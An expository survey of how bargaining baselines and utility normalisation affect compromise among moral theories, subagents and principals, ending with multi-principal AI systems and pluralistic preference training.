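Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue against range normalisation with the case of Sophie, who is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism. On this theory, the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. Sophie gives the other 1% of her credence to a theory that permits or forbids each act, with no degrees in between, and forbids all lying. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, the difference between lying and telling the truth on the second theory is as large as the difference between the best and worst outcomes on the first, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in the second theory were only one in a hundred million.

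Variance normalisation rescales each party's utilities so that every party has the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its utilities from their mean. A party that puts almost every option at one extreme or the other has a large variance for its range, so this method shrinks its utilities more than those of a party with the same range but a smaller variance.

The main argument of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues is that equally credible theories should have equal say. With two options, a theory can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the utilities it assigns to them. A theory that assigns both options the same utility lies on the diagonal and has no influence on the choice. They measure a theory's say by its distance from the diagonal, which is proportional to the standard deviation of its utilities. The same holds for any finite number of options.

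The result depends on how one measures distance. If only the largest difference in any one coordinate counts, the same argument supports range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also argue from voting power that a tiny increase in a theory's credence should improve the decision by the same amount on that theory's own scale, whichever theory it is. They prove that only variance normalisation meets this requirement.

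### Scaling by gains over a baseline

Both methods ignore how much each party brings to the deal. In *Gains from trade* (Armstrong, 2013), a republic that spans a galaxy bargains with a slug that owns at most one leaf. If their utilities have equal ranges, a large part of the galaxy's output goes to the slug. Armstrong's "mutual worth" rule sets each party's utility to 0 for what it has without a deal (the default) and 1 for what it would get if it also controlled the other's decisions. The republic can gain only a leaf from the slug, so the rule multiplies its utility by a huge factor. The slug could gain a galaxy, so its utility gets almost no weight. The argument for this scale is that each side is offering influence over its own decisions, so the unit should reflect what that influence is worth to the other.

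The rule is extremely sensitive to the default. In a commenter's example, Alice and Carol value resources linearly and Alice owns slightly more. Carol therefore has slightly more to gain, so her utility gets the smaller weight, and the sum is largest when Alice gets everything. A small threat can have the same effect. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 dollars, neither can take the other's savings, and party 1 can threaten to do one dollar of damage to party 2. Party 1 could then gain 100 dollars and party 2 could gain 101. The weights are the inverses of these gains, 1/100 and 1/101, so party 1 gets the whole 100 dollars. Under the Nash solution, the same threat is worth 50 cents.

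Armstrong replies that someone who does not know whom they will meet can expect to win about as often as they lose. He also suggests restricting the rule to deals that leave nobody worse off than the default. This would protect Carol but would not help party 2, who ends up with nothing instead of losing a dollar.

### An option that nobody wants

Threats can affect range and variance normalisation even though neither method uses a disagreement point. Suppose A and B must choose between X, which gives them utilities of 1 and 0, and Y, which gives them 0 and 1. The two options tie. Now A becomes able to bring about Z, which is worth 0 to A and −9 to B. Both prefer X to Z, so neither would propose Z.

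| Option | Original utilities | After range normalisation | Total | After variance normalisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) | 1.9 | (1.41, 0.59) | 2.01 |
| Y | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.71, 0.82) | 0.11 |
| Z | (0, −9) | (0, 0) | 0 | (−0.71, −1.41) | −2.12 |

X now wins easily under both rules, although nothing about X or Y has changed. Z stretches B's scale, so the difference between X and Y takes up only a tenth of it. Z has this effect because the arbitrator counts it as an option, though A hasn't threatened to use it or even expressed an intention to. (The variance columns also set each party's mean to 0, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

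Any harm to B, however small, breaks the tie. If Z lowers B's utility by D, range normalisation gives B a weight of 1/(1 + D) relative to A's. The coco value pays the owner of a harmful button in proportion to the damage it could do. Under range normalisation, A can never get more than X, but B's influence on every other decision on the same scale shrinks towards zero as D grows.

Range normalisation is the mutual worth rule with each party's own worst option as the baseline. When utilities are summed, this baseline affects the ranking only by setting the unit of each party's utility.

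### Doing without a default point

Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) makes such hidden baselines explicit. Most of the methods set a party's unit as the amount of utility it would give up to replace one way of making the decision with another. Under range normalisation, the unit is what the party would give up to take control from a nemesis who wants the worst for it. Under the mean–max method, it is what the party would give up to take control from someone who chooses at random. Variance normalisation and the Nash solution do not fit this pattern. The next table applies several methods to the menu with Z, treating all three options as equally likely in a random choice.

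| Method | A party's unit is the gap between | B's weight if A's is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | its worst option and its best | 0.10 |
| Variance | (one standard deviation) | 0.10 |
| Mean difference | two options picked at random, on average | 0.10 |
| Mean–max | the average option and its best | 0.18 |
| Mutual worth, default (0, 0) | the default and its best option | 1 |
| Mutual worth, default Z | the default and its best option | 0.10 |

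Only a default that excludes Z protects B. In 2013, Armstrong suggested replacing the default with an "anti-agent" that wants the opposite of what the party does, or with a randomly chosen agent. An anti-agent would choose Z against B, and a random agent would sometimes do the same.

Armstrong acknowledges that range normalisation seems to invite extortion, but it also has the best formal properties of the individual methods he compares. For example, listing an option twice does not change range normalisation, but it can change all the other methods. Variance normalisation also depends on irrelevant information. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the group will face a decision that matters only to A, and otherwise it will face one that matters just as much, but only to B. Both parties then have the same variance. If B's decision would instead arrive on a page printed in either red or blue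 ink, and the group could choose differently for each colour, B's variance would halve and B's weight would rise by 41%, although nobody cares about the ink.

A commenter on the 2018 post proposed scaling utilities so that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, which would keep far-fetched disasters from affecting anyone's weight. The commenter then noticed that this could leave a party with nothing. If a party needs money more urgently as it gets less, each cut makes a dollar worth more to it, which lowers its weight and leads to further cuts.

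### The zero in a geometric average

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) collects methods that maximise the geometric average of some quantity, or equivalently its expected logarithm. These include Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, a rule for how much of one's wealth to stake on a bet. For a group, the geometric average is the product of everyone's utilities, each raised to the power of that person's share of the total weight.

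Maximising the product of gains over the baseline, as the Nash solution does, removes the need to choose units. Garrabrant argues that a utilitarian, who maximises average utility, needs a unit for each person, and that an egalitarian, who raises the lowest utility, needs both a unit and a zero. If the zeros are known, the two agree under some set of units on the option with the highest geometric average utility, much as equal gains and the greatest total coincide at the Nash solution.

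The zero now has to do all the work. If A and B choose X with probability p and Y otherwise, and B's zero is −z, the product of their utilities is p × (1 − p + z). It is largest at p = (1 + z)/2, or at p = 1 if z is more than 1:

- If B's zero is 0, they toss a fair coin.
- If B's zero is −0.5, X has a 75% chance.
- If B's zero is −1 or lower, they always choose X.

Using Z as the zero therefore gives A everything, as range normalisation does. However, the geometric average responds gradually to small threats, whereas a sum switches from a tie to X as soon as the weights differ. The zero can also be too high. If both parties' zeros were 0.6, no lottery over X and Y would give both a positive utility.

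Garrabrant thinks the zero is easier to find than the unit, and suggests that it should represent some achievable default world. This doesn't settle which achievable world is the default, so it doesn't rule out Z, which is achievable. Armstrong's *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013) shows that fixing the default from outside doesn't stop parties from misreporting their utilities.

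### Restricting the options

A defender of range or variance normalisation can reply that the arbitrator should not have put Z on the list. The easiest way to exclude it is to delete every option that is worse for everyone than some other option. This rule removes Z, but it would not if A slightly enjoyed carrying out the threat, so that Z was worth 1.1 to A. Z would then be A's favourite option and would stay on the list. Under range normalisation, X would still win, with a total of 1.81 against 1 each for Y and Z.

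Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set the scale over all the decisions that might arise, rather than one menu at a time. Scaling each menu separately can lead to a cycle, in which the group chooses the first of three options over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. It also prevents a theory from treating some decisions as more important than others. These reasons are unrelated to threats, but the method also makes it harder to gain from a new threat. If 1% of the expected decisions offer X, Y and Z and the rest offer only X and Y, B's weight is 0.92 under range normalisation and 0.75 under variance normalisation. The threat has more influence under variance normalisation because squaring the differences gives large ones extra weight.

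This approach requires a probability for every menu that might come up. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the probabilities that a decision-maker would assign before seeing any evidence, so A cannot lower B's weight by revealing a new weapon. When several people are involved, their starting probabilities may differ. The arbitrator then has to choose one set, and that choice determines how much the power to cause harm will count.

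The arbitrator could instead exclude every option that leaves someone below their fallback. This rules out Z if B would get 0 without an agreement, but not if A would bring Z about when talks fail. The arbitrator therefore needs a disagreement point again, and must decide which threats may affect it. Excluding Z because A has no right to harm B would avoid that decision, but the arbitrator would then be relying on a theory of rights, as Gauthier's proviso does, to decide what A may do before anyone compares utilities.

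## Choosing a baseline for subagents, moral theories or principals

When a buyer and a seller fail to agree, each keeps what they brought. Moral theories have no such fallback, because a person who is unsure which theory is right will do something in any case, and the theories cannot act separately. The same is true of subagents, the parts of one agent that have different goals, such as saving money and spending it. A principal, someone on whose behalf another acts, may also be unable to leave. For example, the heirs of a family trust usually have to live with what the trustee does.

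In these cases nobody can learn the disagreement point by watching talks fail, so someone has to choose a baseline. The usual argument for individual rationality also no longer applies, because it relies on each party's power to refuse. A baseline that protects a moral theory therefore needs another justification. One candidate is that a theory should influence a decision in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it (how probable they think it is).

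Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat each theory as a party whose utilities measure how good each option is according to that theory. Credences enter the Nash solution as exponents, so it maximises

(x1 − d1)^p1 × (x2 − d2)^p2,

where p1 and p2 are the credences. Splitting a theory with credence 0.5 into copies with 0.2 and 0.3 makes no difference, since the exponents add up. By contrast, someone who simply follows the most probable theory may switch to another when the favourite turns out to have two variants. The Nash solution also avoids a common unit for all theories, which anyone who maximises expected moral value must find. But it needs a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard the bargaining as a metaphor and see no fact about what the theories would do without a deal. They suggest choosing whatever baseline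 leads to satisfactory advice.

### Candidates for "no deal"

- The random-dictator point depends on the odds of the lottery, which may be equal or may match the credences.
- Inaction gives the utilities that follow if the agent does nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention a close relative, the option that is best on non-moral grounds.
- The status quo gives the utilities that follow if the agent carries on as before.
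- Maximin values give what each party can secure on its own.
- The worst outcome gives the lowest utility that any option offers each party. Different options may be worst for different parties, so the point itself may not be feasible.
- A non-cooperative equilibrium gives the utilities that follow when each party's action is its best reply to the others'.
- Prior ownership gives each party a share of the agent's resources and assumes that it spends the share as it likes best.

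Maximin values and equilibria require a game in which each party can act. If a party has no moves and the others could bring about any option, its maximin value is its worst outcome. Giving each theory an imaginary share of the person's money creates such a game. The ownership baseline is then an equilibrium if the best use of each share doesn't depend on how the others spend theirs.

Some theorists also consider cooperation between agents too far apart to communicate, each of whom might serve the others' values in its own region. In this setting, "no deal" clearly means that each agent pursues its own goals with its own resources. Ordinary threats are impossible because the agents cannot send them.

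### Four baselines on one frontier

The frontier through the plans (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. The two parties have equal weight, and the status quo in the third row happens to favor party 1.

| Baseline | Disagreement point | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome among the three plans | (0, 0) | (0.70, 0.70) |
| Random dictator with equal odds | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.70, 0.70) |
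| Status quo | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.73, 0.63) |
| Threat against party 2 | (0, −5) | (1, 0) |

The corner absorbs the change from the worst outcome to the lottery, because both parties' gains shrink equally. From the status quo, the gains at the corner are 0.2 and 0.6. Moving along the line towards (1, 0) changes them to 0.2 + 3t and 0.6 − 7t, and their product is largest when

3(0.6 − 7t) = 7(0.2 + 3t), so t ≈ 0.0095.

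With the threat, the same condition gives t = 0.29, but the line ends at t = 0.1. Party 2 therefore gets nothing, as it would with any fallback below about −2.33.

The baseline also determines how unequal the credences can be before the compromise changes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that with a baseline of (0, 0), the corner remains the solution as long as the credence in theory 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7. With a lottery whose odds match the credences as the baseline, the range shrinks to about 0.44 to 0.56, because credence then counts twice, in the exponents and in the odds. At credences of 0.65 and 0.35, the lottery baseline leads to (0.78, 0.51).

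### Lotteries that may never take place

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, with only two options, the Nash solution from the worst-outcome baseline is the credence-weighted lottery. Using that lottery as the baseline gives the same result. Bargaining improves on the lottery only when there is a good compromise option.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This "proportional chances voting" differs from random dictatorship because the delegates can agree on a compromise before they vote. Every vote changes the odds, so even a large majority gains by winning over a small minority, whereas under majority rule a theory with 51% of the delegates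 would have no need to compromise.

In their example, Kira is choosing dinner:

| Credence | Theory | Dinner it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Only human welfare matters | Pork pie |
| 30% | Pigs matter too, clams do not | Linguine with clams |
| 10% | All animals matter | Lentil curry |
| 20% | Eating pork is forbidden | Linguine or curry |

Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on curry, which few would choose first but none strongly opposes. However, the fallback is not fully defined, because the ban on pork gives no reason to prefer linguine to curry. Without a deal, the chance of curry could be anything from 10% to 30%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set aside the same problem, noting that the random-dictator point generally requires each theory to have a single favourite.

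Threats can also return when a party is indifferent between its best plans. Suppose party 1 gains a version of its favourite plan that harms party 2, with utilities (1, −5) instead of (1, 0). If party 1 would choose the harmful version, the equal-odds baseline becomes (0.5, −2) and the Nash solution gives party 1 everything. Breaking ties in the other party's favour prevents this unless party 1 slightly prefers the harmful version. ROSE points give each party at least as much as a lottery between restrained dictators, but restraining the dictators already requires a disagreement point.

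Some people also object to acting on a lottery. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) discuss someone with 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others. The other theory forbids it, so no deal is possible and the lottery leaves a 10% chance of pushing him. The three philosophers disagree about whether this is acceptable. They offer an alternative in which the theories bargain as if the lottery were real, but the person then takes the most probable option. Similarly, Newberry and Ord's delegates believe that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins.

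This works only because the delegates are imaginary. Real heirs would learn how the trustee decides, and a majority that knew the lottery would never happen would have no reason to compromise.

### Owning a share of the agent

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition that a donor torn between two moral theories should split the money in proportion to the donor's credence in each. In their "moral marketplace", each theory has a representative who owns that share of the donor's resources and can make contracts with the others. The disagreement point is what happens if each representative spends their share alone.

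Lloyd had already shown that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's baselines need not support a proportional split. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens. The soup kitchen theory's utility is linear in money, while the deworming theory is cautious, with utility equal to the square root of its charity's share. With credences as exponents, the Nash solution gives:

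| Baseline | Deworming gets |
|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 43% |
| Credence-weighted lottery | 50% |
| Ownership shares | 60% |

A cautious theory values a lottery less, so it will accept less than 60% for certain. Ownership removes this disadvantage because the baseline is already a riskless 60/40 split, and neither theory can gain unless the other loses.

When both theories' utilities are linear in money, the Nash solution treats a 60/40 split and a lottery with 60/40 odds for the whole sum as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery. The ownership baseline doesn't avoid this objection by itself, because it changes the theories' fallbacks but not how they value risk.

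Theories that own shares of the budget can also make deals. Suppose one theory favours creating happy people and would fund fertility treatment, while another holds that creating people is wrong and would fund contraception. Each values spending the whole budget on its favourite programme at 10, on the opposite programme at −10, and on malaria nets at 3. With equal credences, their spending cancels out, so the baseline is (0, 0). They do best to spend everything on nets, which gives (3, 3). If the first theory has 60% credence and the second 40%, the baseline becomes (2, −2), and the Nash solution assigns about 88% of the money to nets and 12% to fertility treatment.

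A share guarantees a theory control over some money but not any particular result, because another theory's share may be spent undoing the effect. Kaczmarek and colleagues also use the ordinary Nash solution, without exponents, so that credence counts only once, through the shares. This brings back the problem of splitting. On the cornered frontier with equal credences, dividing theory 1 into three identical copies leaves the lottery baseline at (0.5, 0.5), but theory 1's gain now appears three times in the product, so the solution moves from (0.70, 0.70) to about (0.71, 0.67). Exponents prevent this, but credence then counts twice, once in the baseline and once in the exponents.

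When the person can't divide the choice, they give each theory a lottery ticket instead of money. Suppose you can save giraffes trapped in one mineshaft, save canaries trapped in another, or leave both shafts alone and save some of each. You are unsure whether to accept a theory that counts all animals equally or one that gives a canary a quarter of the moral weight of a giraffe.

| Choice | All animals equal | Canaries count a quarter |
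|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Leave both shafts | 16 | 8 |

With equal credences, the lottery is worth 15 to one theory and 7.5 to the other, so both gain from an agreement to leave the shafts alone. If the credence in the first theory is below 40% or above 60%, one of them does better under the lottery than with the shafts left alone, and the best deal becomes a mixture.

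### Inaction and the status quo over time

An inaction baseline, which seems the natural choice, depends on when the agent stops acting and on what counts as an act. Suppose a trustee has a standing order that pays one heir every month. Doing nothing could mean leaving the order in place, which favours that heir, or making no payments. A driver who takes their hands off the wheel is doing nothing in one sense, but the resulting crash would be a poor choice of neutral baseline.

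The trustee must also decide whether to reset the baseline after each decision. If last month's arrangement becomes this month's fallback, an heir who was given a temporary concession can claim it permanently, and an heir who once made the others worse off may bargain from that position in later decisions. If the baseline stays fixed at its starting date, it may describe a situation that no longer exists, such as the family owning a house it has since sold.

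In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong argues that the default most clearly separates threats from offers, since a credible threat worsens the default and a credible offer improves it. He assumes that a default exists and leaves open how to find it, although he thinks a theory of rational choice might supply one. A commenter's extension of the Alice and Carol example shows that the date of the default matters even without threats. Alice, who owns slightly more, would get everything under the mutual worth rule. Before the talks, someone offers a gift that would benefit both but leave Carol slightly ahead. Alice should refuse it, because if she accepted, the rule would give everything to Carol. The commenter suggests setting the default before the offer, but whichever date is chosen, one can still ask why the parties' earlier decisions should count.

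### Options that nobody would choose

The worst-outcome baseline is easy to compute from a list of options, but its dependence on that list is also its weakness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
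| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Nobody should fund the migraine research, since every other proposal is at least as good on both theories. Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories. If he leaves the migraine research out of the bargaining, the worst outcome is (10, 0) and the Nash solution is disease eradication. If he includes it, the worst outcome falls to (−50, 0) and the solution becomes cash transfers. The theory that most opposes the rat experiments therefore loses influence when they are among the options.

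Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst outcome only among options on the Pareto frontier, which restores disease eradication as the chosen option. As with range normalisation, the remedy fails if one theory slightly favours the harmful option. Adding the migraine research doesn't change the random-dictator point, since neither theory ranks that research first.

The baseline also affects fanaticism, the problem of a theory with tiny credence deciding everything because its stakes are enormous. Bargaining seems to prevent this, since multiplying a theory's utilities by a million doesn't change the Nash solution, but the solution still depends on the baseline. Suppose Heiyau has 1% credence in a theory on which insect suffering matters most, and 99% in common-sense morality. Each theory gives its own favourite project a utility of 1 and the other's a utility of 0. If the baseline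 is the worst outcome, (0, 0), the solution is a lottery with a 1% chance of the insect project. If the baseline is instead a catastrophe worth −100 according to common sense and 0 according to the insect theory, the solution is the insect project with certainty. Common sense gains so much from avoiding the catastrophe that, even with 99% credence, it gets no chance of its own project.

In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining to be worse than at least one version of maximising expected moral value. The published version, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, finds bargaining neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

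### One decision or many

A baseline set for each decision separately can also differ from one set for all the decisions together. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also donate either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, which gives most weight to the donation, and a common-sense theory, which gives most weight to the killing.

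| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats the decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which gives each theory an average of 0. If she treats them as one decision, the solution is to follow each theory where it has more at stake, which gives each theory 9.

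Bundling every decision of a lifetime would capture all such gains, but nobody could carry out the calculation. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about which decisions to bundle. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person consider all the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, so on this view she should let two die and reduce extinction risk. The proposal still depends on an account of what someone is able to decide.

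### Why no baseline passes every test

A fixed baseline doesn't stop parties from lying about how much they value the other outcomes. Armstrong proves in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that a party who knows the others' preferences can force any single outcome that beats the default. Suppose three plans are worth (0.9, 0.1), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9) to parties 1 and 2, and the default is (0, 0). The Nash solution is the middle plan. If party 1 claims that the second and third plans are each worth −7 to it, the solution becomes the first plan. If both parties lie this way, they usually end up with the default. Armstrong's proof also covers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the mutual worth rule.

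Lying is less of a problem when one person bargains on behalf of several theories, though that person may exaggerate how much a favourite theory has at stake. Newberry and Ord suggest stipulating that the delegates representing the theories are honest. We can't assume the same of principals or subagents with their own interests.

The other results are as follows, with parties weighted so that duplicates have no effect through the Nash formula itself:

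| Baseline | Well defined? | What does it guarantee? | Does it reward threats? | Can splitting a party change it? | Can a new option change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, equal odds | Except for ties | A chance of one's favourite | If the harm is part of a favourite | Yes | If it becomes a favourite |
| Lottery, credence odds | Except for ties | A chance of one's favourite | If the harm is part of a favourite | No | If it becomes a favourite |
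| Inaction | Ambiguous over time | Only the result of inaction | No | No | No |
| Status quo | Depends on the date | One's current position | If they are already under way | No | No |
| Maximin values | If parties can act | What one can secure alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst outcome | For a given list | Nothing more than the worst | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equilibrium | There may be several | At least one's maximin value | If they are costless | Yes | Yes |
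| Ownership shares | If resources and shares are clear | Control of one's share | If they are costless | No | Yes |

Cournot's (1838) example of two competing mineral springs shows how splitting can change an equilibrium. Two owners who each respond to the other's output earn about 5.56 each. If one of them splits into two independent firms, those firms earn 6.25 together and the other owner's profit falls to about 3.13. An owner could therefore improve its fallback and worsen its rival's without gaining any resources.

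These failures arise because a baseline that guarantees a party something it values has to depend on the party's preferences and the available options, so new options or false reports can change it. Inaction and the status quo avoid this because they don't depend on what the parties want, but they may leave a party with almost nothing or favor whoever happens to like the present arrangement. Maximin values and equilibria reflect what the parties could actually do, including harming others or splitting up.

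Honest reporting also conflicts with compromise. Random dictatorship is truthful, and Gibbard's theorem allows few other truthful rules. But the parties lose the compromise at (0.7, 0.7) if they stop at the lottery, and they again have a reason to lie if they use it as the disagreement point for bargaining.

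## Guarantees for people served by one AI system

People who share an AI system often could have had separate ones, whereas heirs who share a trustee usually cannot leave. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers a couple buying a household robot together and two nations building a powerful AI system together. If either pair cannot agree on how much the system should serve each of them, they fall back on separate systems that may compete. For the nations, this could mean an arms race that leaves both with less time to make their systems safe.

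A shared robot that serves one partner and ignores the other is still Pareto optimal, because any change would make the first partner worse off. Critch therefore wants to add individual rationality, which requires that each principal do at least as well as they would under their best alternative to an agreement.

### No worse off than what

Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot that can do ten hours of chores a week, and each values an hour of its work at 1. At present it works seven hours for Ann and three for Ben. Alternatively, each could have bought a cheaper robot that works four hours. A promise that Ben will be no worse off could then mean four different things:

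| Baseline | Ben's guaranteed hours | Ann's guaranteed hours |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 0 | 0 |
| A system of one's own | 4 | 4 |
| Today's arrangement | 3 | 7 |
| An equal share of control | 5 | 5 |

Guaranteeing everyone at least what they get today uses up all ten hours and rules out any change. Today's arrangement fails if everyone is instead guaranteed at least what they would get from a separate system, because Ben would do better with his own robot.

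*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) discusses a further baseline, the outcome for people who do not state their preferences. Under its participation axiom, telling an AI system what you want must never leave you worse off than saying nothing. A system could violate this axiom by using people's stated preferences to advance an objective that conflicts with their interests.

### Before and after the cake arrives

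A guarantee that holds when the principals sign the agreement may fail later. In *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. They don't care about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

Suppose a robot will give Alice the whole cake if it is red, and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each is 90% sure that the cake is the color that favors them, and values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Both therefore prefer this policy, with an expected value of 0.9 × 30 = 27, to an even split, although it is certain to leave one of them with nothing.

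Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto optimal only if it settles such bets. The robot gives each principal a starting weight and multiplies it by the probability that principal assigned to what the robot has since observed. It then maximises the weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each calculated from that principal's own beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes the ratio to nine to one in Alice's favour. Anyone with more than two thirds of the total weight gets the whole cake, so Alice gets it all. If both had been only 60% sure of their colour, the robot would have halved the cake.

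Small disagreements can accumulate, however. After two observations that Alice considered 60% likely and Bob 40% likely each, Alice has 69% of the weight. The weights stay fixed only if the principals agree about what the robot will observe.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob would each get a slice worth 15 without the shared robot, and that the robot must leave neither of them below that level. The policy depends on when the floor applies:

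| The floor of 15 applies | Best policy that treats both alike | Each expects at the start | The one who predicted wrongly gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone sees the cake | Whole cake to whoever predicted its colour | 27 | 0 |
| Once the colour is known | As above with probability 25%, otherwise half each | 21.75 | 15 on average |
| After any lottery as well | Always half each | 20 | 20 |

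If the floor applies once the colour is known, each unit of protection for the loser, up to 20, lowers each person's expected utility at the start by 0.35.

The argument for a later floor is that the bet appeals to both people only because at least one of them is wrong. Whatever the colour, their utilities total 30 under the bet and 40 if they halve the cake. The objection is that Alice and Bob each know what the other believes and still disagree, so a later floor overrides a choice they both made. Critch concedes that this assumption is unrealistic if Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not. Alice would then want to get Bob's information, perhaps in exchange for some control over the system, before agreeing to any bet.

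Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on a grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wanted it to reach one goal and believed that its moves always succeeded. Principal 2 wanted it to reach a different goal and believed that 20% of its moves failed. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for principal 2's goal. It turned towards principal 1's goal after eight successful moves in a row, which had only a 17% probability under principal 2's beliefs. In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1's weight fell permanently to zero because principal 1 had considered a failure impossible.

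Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward that the losing principal expected at each step, which fell sharply when the agent turned away from that principal. They point out that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation. Unless something holds the loser to the bet, the policy must therefore also give each principal enough to stay at every later stage.

Unlike these robots, the robot in a multi-principal assistance game has to learn what its principals want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which people first choose among options for themselves, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Choosing a worse option to mislead the robot lowers a person's own payoff from that choice, which reduces the incentive to do it. A second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020),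 describes a "collegial" mechanism of this type in which honesty is each person's best strategy whatever the others do. But a robot that maximises the sum can still leave someone worse off than they would be without it.

### Training on a product of values

Developers of language models usually rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The standard method pools everyone's comparisons, which can hide a compromise. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the population values answers A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. Every pooled comparison is a tie, so training cannot identify B as the compromise. Zhong and colleagues instead learn each party's values separately and choose the policy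 with the largest product of the parties' values.

A product needs a zero for each party, but comparisons reveal only differences. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant, C0, to every learned value. With two parties, the policy then maximises

(v1 + C0)(v2 + C0),

where v1 and v2 are the learned values. This is the Nash solution with a disagreement point of −C0 for each party. The constant must be large enough to keep every possible value positive, so the disagreement point is worse than anything the model could do to anyone. Staying above it protects nobody.

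The constant still affects the choice, as Zhong and colleagues note. Suppose answer X is worth 1 to party 1 and −0.6 to party 2, while answer Y is worth 0.1 to both. If C0 is 1.5, the products are 2.25 for X and 2.56 for Y, so Y wins. If C0 is 5, they are 26.4 and 26.0, so X wins. As the constant grows, the rule approaches maximising the sum. Comparisons cannot show which constant is right, because the constant cancels out of each one.

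Zhong and colleagues prove that the loss from having to learn people's values shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of comparisons per party. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies the product objective to a system that learns from several users' pairwise preferences as it runs.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) represents each participant's opinion with a language model. A statement's value to a participant is the probability that their model would write it. The method chooses a lottery over statements that maximises the product of the participants' expected values. Zero is more meaningful in this product because it is the value of a statement that the participant's model would never write.

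This lottery guarantees that no group could do better with its proportional share of the probability. Each of n participants therefore gets an expected value of at least 1/n of the value they place on their favourite statement. For example, if nine people want one statement, a tenth wants another, and neither side values the other's, maximising the sum always produces the majority's statement, while maximising the product gives the minority's a 10% chance.

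Blair and Larson tested the guarantee on small trees of possible texts, each with 81 complete statements. No group could use its own share to improve on the product rule's lottery, however polarised the participants were, but groups could improve on a uniform lottery and on the statement with the largest total value.

The guarantee applies only before the draw, so the tenth person in the example will probably see a statement that gives them nothing. When the participants need a single statement, Blair and Larson instead search for the one that is best for the least satisfied person. By that measure, the statements they found did better than those from several other methods, including the Habermas Machine, which uses a language model to draft statements and a voting procedure to choose among them.

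*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) bases the guarantee on each participant's control over the system's choices. Its rule takes the probability that the system chooses one of a participant's favourite options, and maximises the product of these probabilities across all participants. The disagreement point is having no chance of a favourite. Because the rule counts only favourites, it overlooks compromise options that are nobody's favourite, as random dictatorship does.

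### Training with a floor

A floor can also be an explicit constraint on training. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure each person's welfare as the gain over a model that picks at random between the two options in each request. Their method maximises total welfare while keeping everyone at or above a chosen floor. It gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor and leaves other people's weights unchanged.

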